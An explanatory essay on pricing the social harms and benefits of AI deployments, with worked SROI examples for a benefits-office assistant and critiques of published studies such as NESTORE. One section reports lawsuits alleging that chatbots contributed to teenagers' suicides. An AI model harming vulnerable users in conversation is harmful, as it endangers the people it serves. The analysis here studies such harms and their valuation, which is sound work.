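In the Netherlands, many people who were not victims may have received compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays a newspaper investigation in which insiders said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, almost half of the 43,753 recognised. The ministry did not directly deny this, but said it could not reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. There were also mistakes in the other direction, since 14,805 parents failed a quick first check and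 were recognised only after a full assessment.

The total cost of the Dutch recovery operation is not a usable price either, because a more wasteful operation would have produced a higher figure for the same injury. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or nearly €158,000 per recognised victim. Compensation under the main schemes made up only a quarter of the spending. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the eventual budget at nearly €12 billion.

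Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said that no money could be adequate, but approved the settlement as fair because the court had to decide whether it was a reasonable compromise given the risks of a trial. In a 2026 letter published by the Dutch parliament (the Staten-Generaal), the Dutch government also accepts that for some parents and children no sum can fully make up for its mistakes. An analyst can use past awards to estimate what the benefits office might have to pay if it loses in court, but that payment is a transfer and belongs on a separate list, as with redundancy pay.

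### Discrimination

When an employer's software unfairly rejects one applicant, another usually gets the job, so the wages lost and gained cancel out and a total may show no harm. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency said the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. The settlement comes to at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant. If younger applicants filled the same posts at the same pay, a value map that counted only wages would put the harm at zero.

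Settlements are no easier to use as prices for harms than for benefits. SafeRent, an American company that scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. It denied wrongdoing but also agreed to change how it scored voucher holders, which may be worth more to future tenants than the money. Other claims are still far from having a price. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to bring a collective case against Workday, whose software screens job applications, but did not rule on whether the software discriminated.

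Revealed preference can make a harm look like a benefit. Kelman points out that people sometimes act on racial prejudice and still support laws against discrimination. If tenants pay more to live in a building without minority neighbours, hedonic pricing would count satisfying their prejudice as a benefit. The analyst should leave such a preference out because nobody is morally entitled to have it satisfied.

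A rejected applicant's distress and lost income can be priced, but unequal treatment itself needs a different measure, because it can happen to someone who never finds out. Suppose two systems each wrongly flag 40 of 10,000 claimants. The first flags 0.4% of every group. The second flags 36 of the 2,000 claimants born abroad (1.8%) and 4 of the 8,000 born in the country (0.05%). At £1,500 per wrongful flag, each system does £60,000 of harm, even though the second flags people born abroad at 36 times the rate of everyone else. The error rate for each group shows this disparity, which a higher price per flag would not reveal.

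### Deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have sued AI companies over suicides. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and others, without disclosing the terms. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. An analyst can't get a price from a confidential settlement, and even a published amount would not prove that the chatbot caused the death.

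The value of a statistical life (VSL) can express one part of this harm, a small rise in risk spread over many users. If a chatbot raised the yearly risk of suicide by one in a million for five million users, it would be expected to cause five deaths a year. At $10 million each, that is $50 million a year, enough to justify a large investment in safety features. Nobody has measured the true effect, so the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration.

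The method fits suicide less well than air pollution, because someone in a suicidal crisis might say they would pay nothing to reduce their own risk of death. Using that answer would give the least protection to those in most danger. A child can't give a meaningful answer. The analyst should therefore use the standard VSL for everyone, even when this means valuing a user's life more highly than the user did at the time.

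Grief needs its own row, because people's willingness to pay for their own safety does not measure what their families would suffer. The second Robodebt settlement also treats grief separately, by letting people claim for a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

A net figure can also conceal deaths. Suppose a chatbot talks 12 people out of suicide in a year and contributes to the suicides of 10 others. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the net benefit is $20 million. This may be a reason to keep the chatbot running, but the 10 families receive none of that benefit. If the company knowingly left a fault in place, saving 12 people does not excuse it. The analyst should show both numbers, and investigators should examine the 10 deaths individually. The VSL is irrelevant to who was responsible for those deaths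 and what the company owes the families.

### Rare catastrophes

The largest harm that economists have tried to price with the value of a statistical life (VSL) is human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

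How much to spend depends on whether spending works. In Jones's main scenario, the risk arises once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly:

share = (risk × removable part × value of life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

The value of life here is about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for the ten-year wait. For a 1% risk, the shortcut formula gives (0.01 × 0.5 × 120) − (1 ÷ (0.5 × 10)), or 40%. The shortcut is inaccurate for a result this large, because people value each remaining pound more as they give up more of their income. The full model gives 15.8%.

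| Assumed risk of extinction | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

With Jones's other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. Raising the assumed risk from 0.1% to 0.5% therefore raises the justified spending from nothing to a twelfth of national income. Which risk is right cannot be determined from the record of past extinctions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

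Halving the value of life to $5 million also cuts the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk to 8.3%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would be 5.9%. These results ignore people not yet born, and counting a future generation as large as the present population raises the main result to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs and a risk between 0% and 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best share was zero. So the case for spending a substantial amount is fairly strong for anyone who puts the risk at 0.5% or more and thinks the money would do some good, but the exact percentage deserves little trust.

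*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even if the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is only about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. This figure assumes that the payment eliminates the risk, so it is the most that safety could be worth, not a recommended budget.

Both calculations stretch the VSL well beyond its usual range. The VSL comes mostly from choices about risks of one in 10,000 or less, and Jones applies it to a risk of one in 100. Economists have also disagreed about which way to adjust it. Richard Posner, an American judge, valued each life at only $50,000 when assessing the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a small risk to a life does not make that life worth less, and uses $5 million. For six billion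 people, the loss is $300 trillion at Posner's price and $30,000 trillion at $5 million each. The objection is persuasive because a VSL is meant for small risks.

These figures do not belong in the value map of a single deployment. At £2 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost £16,000 trillion. If an analyst guessed that the benefits office's assistant had a one in a trillion chance of causing them, the expected harm would be £16,000. A guess of one in a billion would make it £16 million, far more than any other row. Nobody has evidence that could show which guess is closer. The developers and governments who control the underlying model are better placed to assess catastrophic risk, and should do so for the model as a whole.

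## Working through a calculation with numbers

Suppose a larger benefits office has 200,000 claimants, and its AI assistant costs a net £1.0 million a year, after subtracting the £112,000 in wages that the office saves by dismissing four call-centre staff. All the figures in this example are invented except the Treasury's price of £13,000 for a WELLBY, so the result is not evidence about any real assistant.

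### One year's value map

| Outcome | Quantity | Price per unit | Deadweight | Attribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants save time | 200,000 hours | £8 | 25% | 10% | £1.08m |
| Claimants feel less anxious | 5,000 people × 0.05 WELLBYs | £13,000 | 40% | 20% | £1.56m |
| Staff lose their jobs | 4 people | −£60,000 | 0% | 0% | −£0.24m |
| Power plants emit more pollution | 100 MWh | −£100 | 0% | 0% | −£0.01m |
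| The office wrongly flags people for fraud | 400 people | −£2,500 | 0% | 0% | −£1.00m |
| Total | | | | | £1.39m |

The two benefits come from these sums:

time saved = 200,000 × £8 × 0.75 × 0.90 = £1.08m

less anxiety = 5,000 × 0.05 × £13,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 = £1.56m

Dividing the total of £1.39 million by the £1.0 million investment gives an SROI ratio of 1.39:1. After paying for the assistant, society is £390,000 better off.

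The harms have no deductions because their quantities already exclude anything that would have happened without the assistant. For example, the 400 people are those the office would not otherwise have accused. The £60,000 per dismissed worker lies between the earlier estimates for strong and weak job markets. That figure covers several years of losses, while the investment reflects only one year of saved wages, so a longer study would make the dismissals look less costly.

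The two benefits could overlap, since spending less time waiting may make some people less anxious. But only 5,000 of the 200,000 claimants are in both rows, and their share of the time saved is worth £27,000. Even if all £27,000 were double-counted, the ratio would still be 1.36.

### Where the harms go

As in the lunch club example, the ratio would be lower if the analyst added the harms to the investment instead of subtracting them from the benefits, as SROI rules require:

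harms subtracted from benefits: (£2.64m − £1.25m) ÷ £1.00m = 1.39

harms added to the investment: £2.64m ÷ (£1.00m + £1.25m) = 1.17

The net benefit is £390,000 either way. Fujiwara (2015) made the same criticism with an example in which one set of data gives a ratio of 3:1 or 1.7:1. Benefits of £500, harms of £200 and a cost of £100 would produce both ratios.

Social Value UK replied that its guidance clearly puts harms in the numerator, and that readers can calculate the ratio in other ways if the analyst publishes the underlying figures. A fixed rule stops analysts from picking whichever version looks better, but it doesn't help a funder who compares an SROI ratio with a benefit-cost ratio from an analyst who counted harms as costs.

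HM Treasury accepts either treatment in a benefit-cost ratio but tells analysts to explain how the choice affects the result. It also defines a separate measure, the return on public sector cost, which subtracts costs to everyone else from the benefits and divides the remainder by the cost to the public sector. For this office, that measure is also 1.39, which is the return on each pound of public money, whereas 1.17 is the return on each pound of cost, whoever bears it.

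The SROI rule exaggerates failure as well as success. Subtracting harms from benefits gives a higher ratio than adding them to costs when benefits exceed harms and costs combined, and a lower ratio when benefits fall short. Suppose the analyst prices a wrongful flag at £30,000, a round figure slightly above the Dutch minimum compensation of €30,000. The 400 flags then cost £12 million, and the ratio is −9.6:1. Adding the harms to costs instead would give 0.20:1, making the project look weak rather than very harmful.

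The ratio also depends on how the analyst counts savings. If the analyst counted the £112,000 in saved wages as a benefit instead of subtracting it from the investment, the ratio would be 1.35.

### Costs that other people bear

Fujiwara also objected that SROI counts mainly the costs of the organisation running the activity. Social Value UK confirmed that the investment should include the costs necessary for the activity. It said analysts could count other people's lost opportunities as outcomes if these were material, and agreed that the guidance should be clearer.

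Suppose welfare charities spend £200,000 worth of advisers' time helping claimants use the assistant, and other clients wait longer as a result. Leaving out the £200,000 keeps the ratio at 1.39. Entering it as a negative outcome lowers the ratio to 1.19, and adding it to the investment lowers it to 1.16. Social Value UK's solution works if the analyst thinks to ask the charities, but an analyst who takes the investment from the office's accounts may not. Claimants' own time is also easy to overlook. The hour each of them saves must be net of the time they spend using the assistant.

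### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions the result depends on. The analyst changes one, recalculates the ratio, and restores the original figure before changing the next. The last column below gives the break-even value, or switching value, at which the ratio is 1.

| Assumption | Original figure | Changed to | New ratio | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
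| Value of an hour | £8 | £6 | 1.12 | £5.11 |
| Deadweight for time saved | 25% | 50% | 1.03 | 52% |
| Price of a WELLBY | £13,000 | £10,000 | 1.03 | £9,750 |
| WELLBYs gained per less anxious person | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.0375 |
| Loss per dismissed worker | £60,000 | £120,000 | 1.15 | £157,500 |
| Pollution damage per MWh | £100 | £1,000 | 1.30 | £4,000 |
| Number of wrongful flags | 400 | 800 | 0.39 | 556 |
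| Price of a wrongful flag | £2,500 | £30,000 | −9.61 | £3,475 |

Pollution hardly affects the result, since the damage per MWh would have to be 40 times as high to cancel the net benefit. The analyst's remaining time is better spent on the anxiety and the wrongful flags.

The anxiety row is the most fragile. The ratio stays above 1 across the Treasury's whole range of WELLBY prices, but the net benefit disappears if the gain per person is 0.0375 points instead of 0.05. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.05, and far more to distinguish 0.05 from 0.0375. If the gain is instead 0.2 points for three months, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect it, provided the survey takes place during those months.

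Published studies also find that a few assumptions matter most. NIAA's *Calculating the SROI and testing assumptions*, from an Australian government agency, found that a programme's forecast ratio depended mainly on the expected number of cases and on the financial proxy for the justice system's gains from changes in detention. It recommended collecting more data on the most sensitive assumptions. The ratio stayed above 1:1 in every scenario tested, but this is reassuring only if the scenarios covered sufficiently unfavourable assumptions. If the benefits office's analyst tested only £2,000 and £3,000 for a wrongful flag, the ratios would be 1.59 and 1.19, and the assistant's ratio would seem safely above 1:1. A break-even value avoids this problem because the analyst does not have to choose which prices to test.

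Changing one assumption at a time can also miss the combined effect of several changes. A WELLBY price of £10,000 gives a ratio of 1.03, and a price of £3,000 per wrongful flag gives 1.19, but the two together give 0.83. For expensive and risky projects, HM Treasury suggests Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer recalculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. A small study can test a few combinations by hand, including one in which every doubtful assumption turns out badly.

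Forecasts need a further correction because planners tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. HM Treasury requires an explicit adjustment for this optimism bias, based on the organisation's own past errors where it has records. If the assistant cost 10% more than planned and its benefits were 10% smaller, the ratio would fall from 1.39 to 1.02.

### What a break-even price adds

The break-even price of a wrongful flag is what remains after paying for everything else, divided by the number of people wrongly flagged:

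(£2.64m − £0.25m − £1.00m) ÷ 400 = £3,475

The break-even point is the same whether the analyst subtracts the harms from the benefits or adds them to the investment, because both versions of the ratio equal 1 when the benefits equal the investment plus the harms.

This threshold is more useful to a decision-maker than the ratio. The ratio of 1.39 is based on £2,500 of harm per false accusation, so it is of little use to a manager who disagrees with that figure. With the threshold, managers need to decide only whether the harm is above or below £3,475. Suppose one manager thinks it is £5,000 and another £30,000. Their ratios would be 0.39 and −9.61, but they don't have to agree on a figure, because at either price the office should not use the assistant in its present form.

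The office can also use the threshold to decide what it needs to find out. The harm in the earlier survey example was £1,500, well below the threshold of £3,475, while the Dutch minimum payment of about £25,500 is far above it. A figure below the threshold is plausible if most wrongful flags end with a short phone call, but much less plausible if they stop people's payments for months. The office can check its records to see which is more common.

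HM Treasury requires break-even values for the preferred option in any appraisal. It also suggests using them for benefits that nobody can price, and explaining whether the required value is likely. It tells analysts not to reject a project just because its ratio is below a fixed level, since a project with a ratio below 1 may have large unpriced benefits.

The threshold still depends on the values in the other rows. It would be £2,575 at the Treasury's low WELLBY price and £4,375 at the high one, so a manager who puts the harm at £3,000 should not treat £3,475 as exact. The threshold also does not resolve the earlier objection based on claimants' rights.

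Managers can also use break-even prices to compare ways of running the assistant. Suppose a human check of every flag would cost £300,000 a year and prevent 300 of the 400 wrongful ones. The check is worthwhile if a false accusation does more than £1,000 of harm. With it, the break-even price for the whole deployment rises to £10,900, because only 100 people are still wrongly flagged:

(£2.64m − £0.25m − £1.30m) ÷ 100 = £10,900

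At the original price of £2,500 per flag, the ratio rises from 1.39 to 1.65. Managers who price the harm between £1,000 and £10,900 should therefore all support using the assistant with the check.

### When benefits last longer than a year

Suppose claimants learn from the assistant how to fill in their forms, so that one year's help keeps saving them time for two more years. They forget some of it and the forms change, so the benefit has a drop-off of 20% a year. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the row for time saved becomes:

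| Year | Value after drop-off | Divide by | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.080m | 1.035 | £1.043m |
| 2 | £0.864m | 1.035² = 1.071 | £0.807m |
| 3 | £0.691m | 1.035³ = 1.109 | £0.623m |
| Total | £2.635m | | £2.47m |

If the other rows last only one year, discounting them too gives a ratio of 2.77, double the original. If wrongful flags also did harm for three years, with the same first-year price and drop-off, the ratio would be 1.45. An analyst who extends a benefit should therefore check whether any harms last as long.

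If claimants save time in later years only because the office keeps running the assistant, the analyst also has to include those years' costs in the investment. Dividing three years of benefits by one year's cost would greatly overstate the return.

The 3.5% rate used here and in earlier examples was the British government's headline rate until autumn 2026. The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It updated the Green Book on 28 October, and the University of York (2026) reports that the new rate is 3%.

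The change followed an independent review by Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The old rate had three parts:

0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The 0.5% reflects a preference for having things sooner. The middle part allows for economic growth. If people become 2% richer each year, an extra pound will matter less to them, and the multiplier of 1 measures how quickly its value to them falls as they get richer. The last 1% allows for the risk of a catastrophe.

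Freeman and Groom proposed slower growth, a higher multiplier, and a deduction because money is especially valuable if the economy suffers a rare disaster:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, expert opinion and international guidelines. They then added 1 percentage point because a project's benefits are uncertain and tend to be smaller when the economy does badly.

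In the three-year example, lowering the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% raises the value of the time saved only from £2.47 million to £2.50 million. Raising the drop-off from 20% to 40% would cut it to £2.00 million, so evidence on how long the benefit lasts matters far more than the discount rate. The discount rate matters more for distant effects, since a harm of £1 million in 30 years has a present value of £356,000 at 3.5% and £412,000 at 3%.

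Freeman and Groom also recommended ending the separate 1.5% discount rate for health. Analysts would instead convert health effects into money, at a price that could rise by about 2% a year, and discount them at the ordinary rate. According to the University of York, the government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. An analyst valuing a lasting effect on wellbeing should therefore check the current Green Book before using the old 1.5%.

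### Whose pounds count for more

Richer people tend to be willing to pay more for the same benefit, so unweighted totals can lead a funder to choose the wrong project. Suppose an office that serves wealthy taxpayers could use a similar assistant, and its users would pay £30 to save an hour, compared with £8 for benefit claimants. With the same deductions, saving 200,000 hours would be worth £4.05 million to the taxpayers and £1.08 million to the claimants. A funder who looked only at these totals would help the taxpayers, even if an hour mattered just as much to the claimants.

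HM Treasury calculates a group's distributional weight from its median income, after adjusting for the size and make-up of households:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The exponent, 1.3, is an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. The weight is 2^1.3, or 2.46, for a group with half the national median income, and 0.41 for a group with twice the median. If claimants have the lower income and taxpayers the higher, the weighted value of an hour is £19.70 for a claimant and £12.18 for a taxpayer, which reverses the ranking.

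Applying the claimants' weight to the time saved raises its value from £1.08 million to £2.66 million and the ratio from 1.39 to 2.97. But the analyst has to treat harms the same way. If the £2,500 price of a wrongful flag comes from asking claimants what they would pay to avoid one, it needs the same weight, and the ratio falls to 1.51. Weighting only the benefits would therefore make the ratio nearly twice as high as weighting both.

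The anxiety row needs no weight, because a WELLBY has the same price for rich and poor. The calculation assumes that the dismissed staff, the people exposed to pollution and the taxpayers who fund the office have average incomes, so their weight is 1.

The weight is sensitive to both the claimants' income and the exponent. If their median income were 60% of the national figure instead of half, the weight would be 1.94, and at 40% it would be 3.29. The exponent is uncertain too. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, which give weights of 2.00, 2.46 and 2.83 for a group with half the median income. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both weights and discounting, which would make the weight 2.38. HM Treasury requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results together, so that readers can see how much weighting changes the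 results.

The analyst also has to find out who ends up with the benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits can pass from one market to another. For example, if a new bus route raises rents in a poor area, some of the gain goes to landlords. A landlord could also take part of a cash gain through higher rent, but saved time is harder for anyone else to capture.

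The office's analyst has good reason to use weights. One objection is that a project should produce the largest total gain because taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to redistribute money, but the office can't raise benefit rates to make up for a bad assistant. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the American research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies and non-profits could use weights to overcome bias against people on lower incomes.

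Social Value UK accepted Fujiwara's point that some valuation methods give more weight to richer people, but replied that SROI is still an improvement when organisations would otherwise ignore the people they affect. That is a fair reason to include claimants in the account, but it doesn't justify valuing their gains and losses in pounds without weighting for income, since the correction needs only an income figure and one multiplication.

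## Checking a finished study

Most people who rely on an SROI ratio did not calculate it, but if the analyst has published the value map, they can test the ratio in an afternoon by redoing the sums, removing the largest row and looking up where the prices came from. The SROI study of NESTORE, a virtual health coach for older people, is worth checking this way because it comes closest to an SROI study of an AI deployment and its tables contain nearly every figure needed for the check.

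### What NESTORE was

NESTORE was an EU-funded prototype, and the project held its final workshop in February 2021, according to AGE Platform Europe's *Difficult roads bring to wonderful destinations*. Sensors and a wearable device tracked the user's activity, sleep and social contact, and a decision support system used the data to suggest exercises, meals and mental training. *Hi This Is NESTORE, Your Personal Assistant* also describes a chatbot and software that recognises food in photographs. But NESTORE was only partly AI, because it also used fixed rules, many of which experts wrote in advance. For example, the system strongly recommended mental training to anyone with accuracy below 60% on its cognitive tests.

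Lettieri, Biasin and colleagues (2021), in *SROI Methods for Impact Assessment in Economy of Wellbeing*, forecast what would happen if public health services gave the finished NESTORE coach to healthy people aged 40 to 79 in Lombardy, Catalonia and South Holland. They assumed 64.2% would use it, based on an earlier estimate of people's intention to use such a coach. The health services would pay €600 per user per year, a figure the researchers estimated with NESTORE's developers and describe as optimistic. The forecast covers ten years and uses a 3.5% discount rate.

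### The row that decides the ratio

The largest benefit in the value map is the users' lower risk of disease. Lettieri and colleagues priced it at the yearly cost of a gym membership plus a nutritionist. They call this willingness to pay, but they did not ask anyone what they would pay. They then multiplied the price by the number of users, not by the number whose health improved. Users and years appear in both the benefit and the cost, so they cancel out, and the row's contribution in Lombardy takes one line to check:

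€1,265 × 0.95 ÷ €600 = 2.00

The 0.95 is the share of the benefit that the researchers credited to NESTORE. The row would contribute 2.00 even if nobody's health improved.

| | Lombardy | Catalonia | South Holland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed users | 1.71 million | 2.36 million | 0.65 million |
| Yearly price of a gym and a nutritionist | €1,265 | €1,061 | €1,344 |
| Published SROI ratio | 2.28 | 2.59 | 3.34 |
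| Ratio without the users' row | 0.27 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Ratio without the users' row or avoided sick days | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Users would probably value a useful coach at more than nothing, so removing the row is too harsh. Assuming every other figure is right, NESTORE would break even if users valued it at about €460 a year in Lombardy and about €55 in Catalonia. A survey could have tested whether users valued it that much.

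The value of the avoided sick days is also doubtful. The researchers treated every user as 65 years old at the start, so users would be 75 by the end, yet they priced each day of avoided illness at an average day's wage. They also took the number of days from typical hospital stays, so they counted each avoided case of high blood pressure as saving 6.9 days of work a year, although most people with high blood pressure do not go to hospital for it. Without this row and the users' row, the ratio is below 1 in all three regions.

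The remaining benefits come from research on exercise and diet, not on NESTORE. Lettieri and colleagues found studies in which active women had a 25% lower risk of stroke and women who ate well had a 26% lower risk. They combined the two:

0.25 + 0.26 − (0.25 × 0.26) = 44.5%

They then applied the 44.5% to every woman who used the coach. This assumes that none of them exercised or ate well beforehand and that all of them did afterwards. If the coach changed the habits of only a quarter of users, the benefits outside the users' row would fall to a quarter of their value, and the ratios without that row would be 0.07, 0.23 and 0.30. The published ratio for Lombardy, which includes that row, would fall only from 2.28 to 2.07.

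These sums don't depend on how well the AI works, so a printed exercise plan with the same cost and number of users would have the same ratio.

### Deductions of zero

Lettieri and colleagues set deadweight, displacement and drop-off at zero. They list this as a limitation, explaining that estimating deadweight normally requires a control group, which a forecast does not have. But zero is also an estimate, and an implausible one, because many people keen enough on their health to want a coach would exercise anyway. With deadweight of 50%, the three published ratios would fall to 1.14, 1.30 and 1.67. NESTORE's developers had planned pilots with 20 users and 10 non-users in each country. These were far too small to detect a reduction in strokes but might have given a first idea of whether the coach changed anyone's habits.

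A drop-off of zero means users keep following the advice for ten years. For displacement, the researchers considered only whether healthier users could make people elsewhere less healthy. They did not ask what else the health service would have bought with the money. Supplying NESTORE in Lombardy would cost about €1.03 billion a year, and patients who lost other care to pay for it would be worse off.

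The attribution figure can also mislead. The researchers define attribution as the share of an outcome that others caused, then enter 95% for the share that NESTORE caused. A reader who applied that definition to the 95% would calculate a ratio of 0.12 for Lombardy instead of 2.28.

In the forecast, NESTORE prevents 12 strokes a year per 100,000 users in Lombardy, 158 in Catalonia and 202 in South Holland. The assumed reduction in risk is the same everywhere, so the gap must come from the disease statistics. It is hard to believe that healthy people in Catalonia have 13 times as many strokes as healthy people in Lombardy. The forecast also puts the health service's cost for a year of Alzheimer's disease at €33,704 in South Holland and a little over €4,000 in the other two regions. Lettieri and colleagues warn that national sources measure these things differently, which makes the results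 hard to compare. South Holland's higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that NESTORE would work better there.

### Missing rows and a misleading comparison

A system that records people's sleep, meals and social contacts could harm their privacy. The researchers mention that a supplier might sell users' data to third parties, but left this out because of its technical complexity and privacy implications. The value map also has no row for bad advice, such as a diet that does not suit a user's illness.

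The study includes one loss, the wages that professional carers lose if fewer people have strokes. But Lettieri and colleagues also counted the same wages as a saving for the people who would have hired the carers, so the two entries cancel out. In South Holland, carers are forecast to lose 575 jobs a year, and the ratio would be the same if they lost none. The study leaves out any distress the carers suffer. It also leaves out some benefits, because the researchers counted only the effects of exercise and diet, although NESTORE also aimed to improve users' memory and social lives.

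Lettieri and colleagues compare their SROI ratios with a "cost-benefit analysis" to show what SROI adds. That analysis gives ratios of 0.13 in Lombardy, 0.47 in Catalonia and 0.66 in South Holland, so they conclude that NESTORE is good value by SROI but poor value by cost-benefit analysis. However, their cost-benefit analysis counts only the health service's savings. If it covered everyone affected and used the same prices as SROI, it would give much the same answer. The lower figures are still useful to whoever pays for NESTORE, since Lombardy's health service would recover 13 cents of each euro it spent.

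Only NESTORE's own consortium validated the model, so its approval was not an independent check. The researchers call this validation weak. The study also appeared in a book whose two editors were the project's scientific coordinator and its project coordinator, according to CORDIS's *Empowering older people to live independently*. None of this makes the arithmetic wrong, and Lettieri and colleagues published enough of it for others to find the problems.

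### A ratio of 36 and a ratio of 1.10

Analysts have made similar mistakes in studies unrelated to AI. The size of a study's ratio is not a reliable sign of these mistakes.

*Economic evaluation of a community health worker model for tuberculosis care* (Vo, Forse and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of 36.08 for a programme in Ho Chi Minh City in which community health workers looked for people with tuberculosis and supported them through treatment. A high ratio is plausible because treatment can save a life at low cost, and the researchers cite another study that put the return on tuberculosis care in Vietnam and Laos at $4 to $49 per dollar. They also cut their first estimate of the benefits by 87%, mostly to exclude patients whom the national programme would have treated anyway.

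About a third of the remaining value is money that other funders gave to tuberculosis work because of the programme. That money funds future projects, and there is no outcome to count until they improve someone's life. Without the money, the ratio is 23.67. The study also seems to count survival twice, once as patients' future income and once through a price per year of life. That price is derived from the value of a statistical life, which already reflects what people would pay to go on living.

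The sensitivity analysis does not help with either problem. Vo and colleagues varied only the discount rate, from 0% to 10%, and the ratio stayed between 31.66 and 39.00. They did not vary the price of a year of life, although the row that uses it made up nearly two thirds of the benefits before deductions, so the narrow range is weak evidence that the result is robust.

A ratio close to 1 can look more credible than a high one. *Use of a forecast SROI analysis to evaluate a health bus intervention* (Hosseini Jebeli, Vale and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a bus in Sunderland that offered walk-in appointments with a doctor or nurse to people at risk from alcohol or drugs. Staff saw 164 people and referred 18 of them for further care. The service cost £102,473, and the ratio was 1.10. Two thirds of the value came from avoided hospital costs for the lung disease COPD, at £40,971 per patient.

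The researchers cite *The burden of COPD in the U.K* (2003) for the price of £40,971, but its summary puts the direct cost at £819.42 per patient per year. The price they used is exactly 50 times that. Inflation since 2003 explains only a small part of the difference. Fifty years of costs could explain it, but their study covers one year, so the higher figure is most likely a mistake.

The value map also uses all 18 referrals three times, once each for COPD, asthma, and anxiety and depression. Some patients had more than one illness, but all 18 are unlikely to have had all three. The first three ratios below are the researchers' own, and the others follow from their tables.

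| Assumption | Ratio |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.10 |
| Deadweight of 40% instead of 25% | 0.88 |
| The bus refers 6% of patients instead of 11% | 0.61 |
| COPD costs £819.42 per patient | 0.38 |
| Each referral is for one illness, with six referrals for each | 0.38 |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.14 |

The asthma price may also be too high. Hosseini Jebeli and colleagues used £18,333 per patient, citing a 2023 report by the charity Asthma + Lung UK. *Investing in breath* (2023), a technical report from the same charity with a slightly different title, gives a direct cost of £2,477 a year for even severe asthma.

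Some of the bus study's choices make the ratio too low. The researchers halved the effect of each referral to allow for what would have happened without the bus, then deducted 25% for deadweight, which appears to subtract the same thing twice. Undoing the halving would raise the ratio to 0.74 with the lower COPD price. They also left out any improvement in patients' wellbeing, which might be the bus's main benefit. So the corrected figures show only that the published 1.10 does not support the claim that the bus paid for itself, not that the bus was a waste of money.

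### How common are these faults?

Published ratios vary widely. *From Principles to Practice* (2026), an analysis of 383 SROI reports in Social Value International's database, found ratios from 0.83 to 65, with a median of 4.44. Sillcox and colleagues found ratios from 1.20 to 11, with a median of 5, in 12 studies of programmes for older people. Vo and colleagues cite a review of 26 public health studies with a median of 5.09. The medians are close, but that is weak evidence of their accuracy if analysts in all three collections tend to leave out the same deductions.

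An analysis of 383 reports used a computer to search each one for words that indicate the required steps. It found all four adjustments (deadweight, attribution, displacement and drop-off) in only 5.2% of the reports and none in 87%. When a simulation applied typical deductions to the reports that lacked them, the median ratio fell from 4.44 to 2.23. Four deductions of about 16% each would have the same effect, so the correction is not extreme.

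But the search probably missed a lot. It found financial proxies in only 14.4% of reports, according to the companion page *SROI Calculation Elements*, although nobody can calculate an SROI ratio without them. Some analysts may have used other words or put their value maps in separate spreadsheets. The search found proxies in 55 reports and all four adjustments in 20. If it missed the adjustments as often as the proxies, the true share of reports with all four could be nearer 36% than 5.2%. The simulation would then have applied deductions to many ratios that already included them, and the true median would lie between 2.23 and 4.44.

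A keyword search can also overcount complete reports. Lettieri and colleagues name all four adjustments in the NESTORE study and give a percentage for each, so the search would probably count it as one of the few complete reports, even though three of the percentages are zero. This may partly explain why the search found all four adjustments in 22.5% of forecasts but only 3.2% of studies of past results. An analyst making a forecast has to write down assumptions, and a keyword search can find them even if they are poor.

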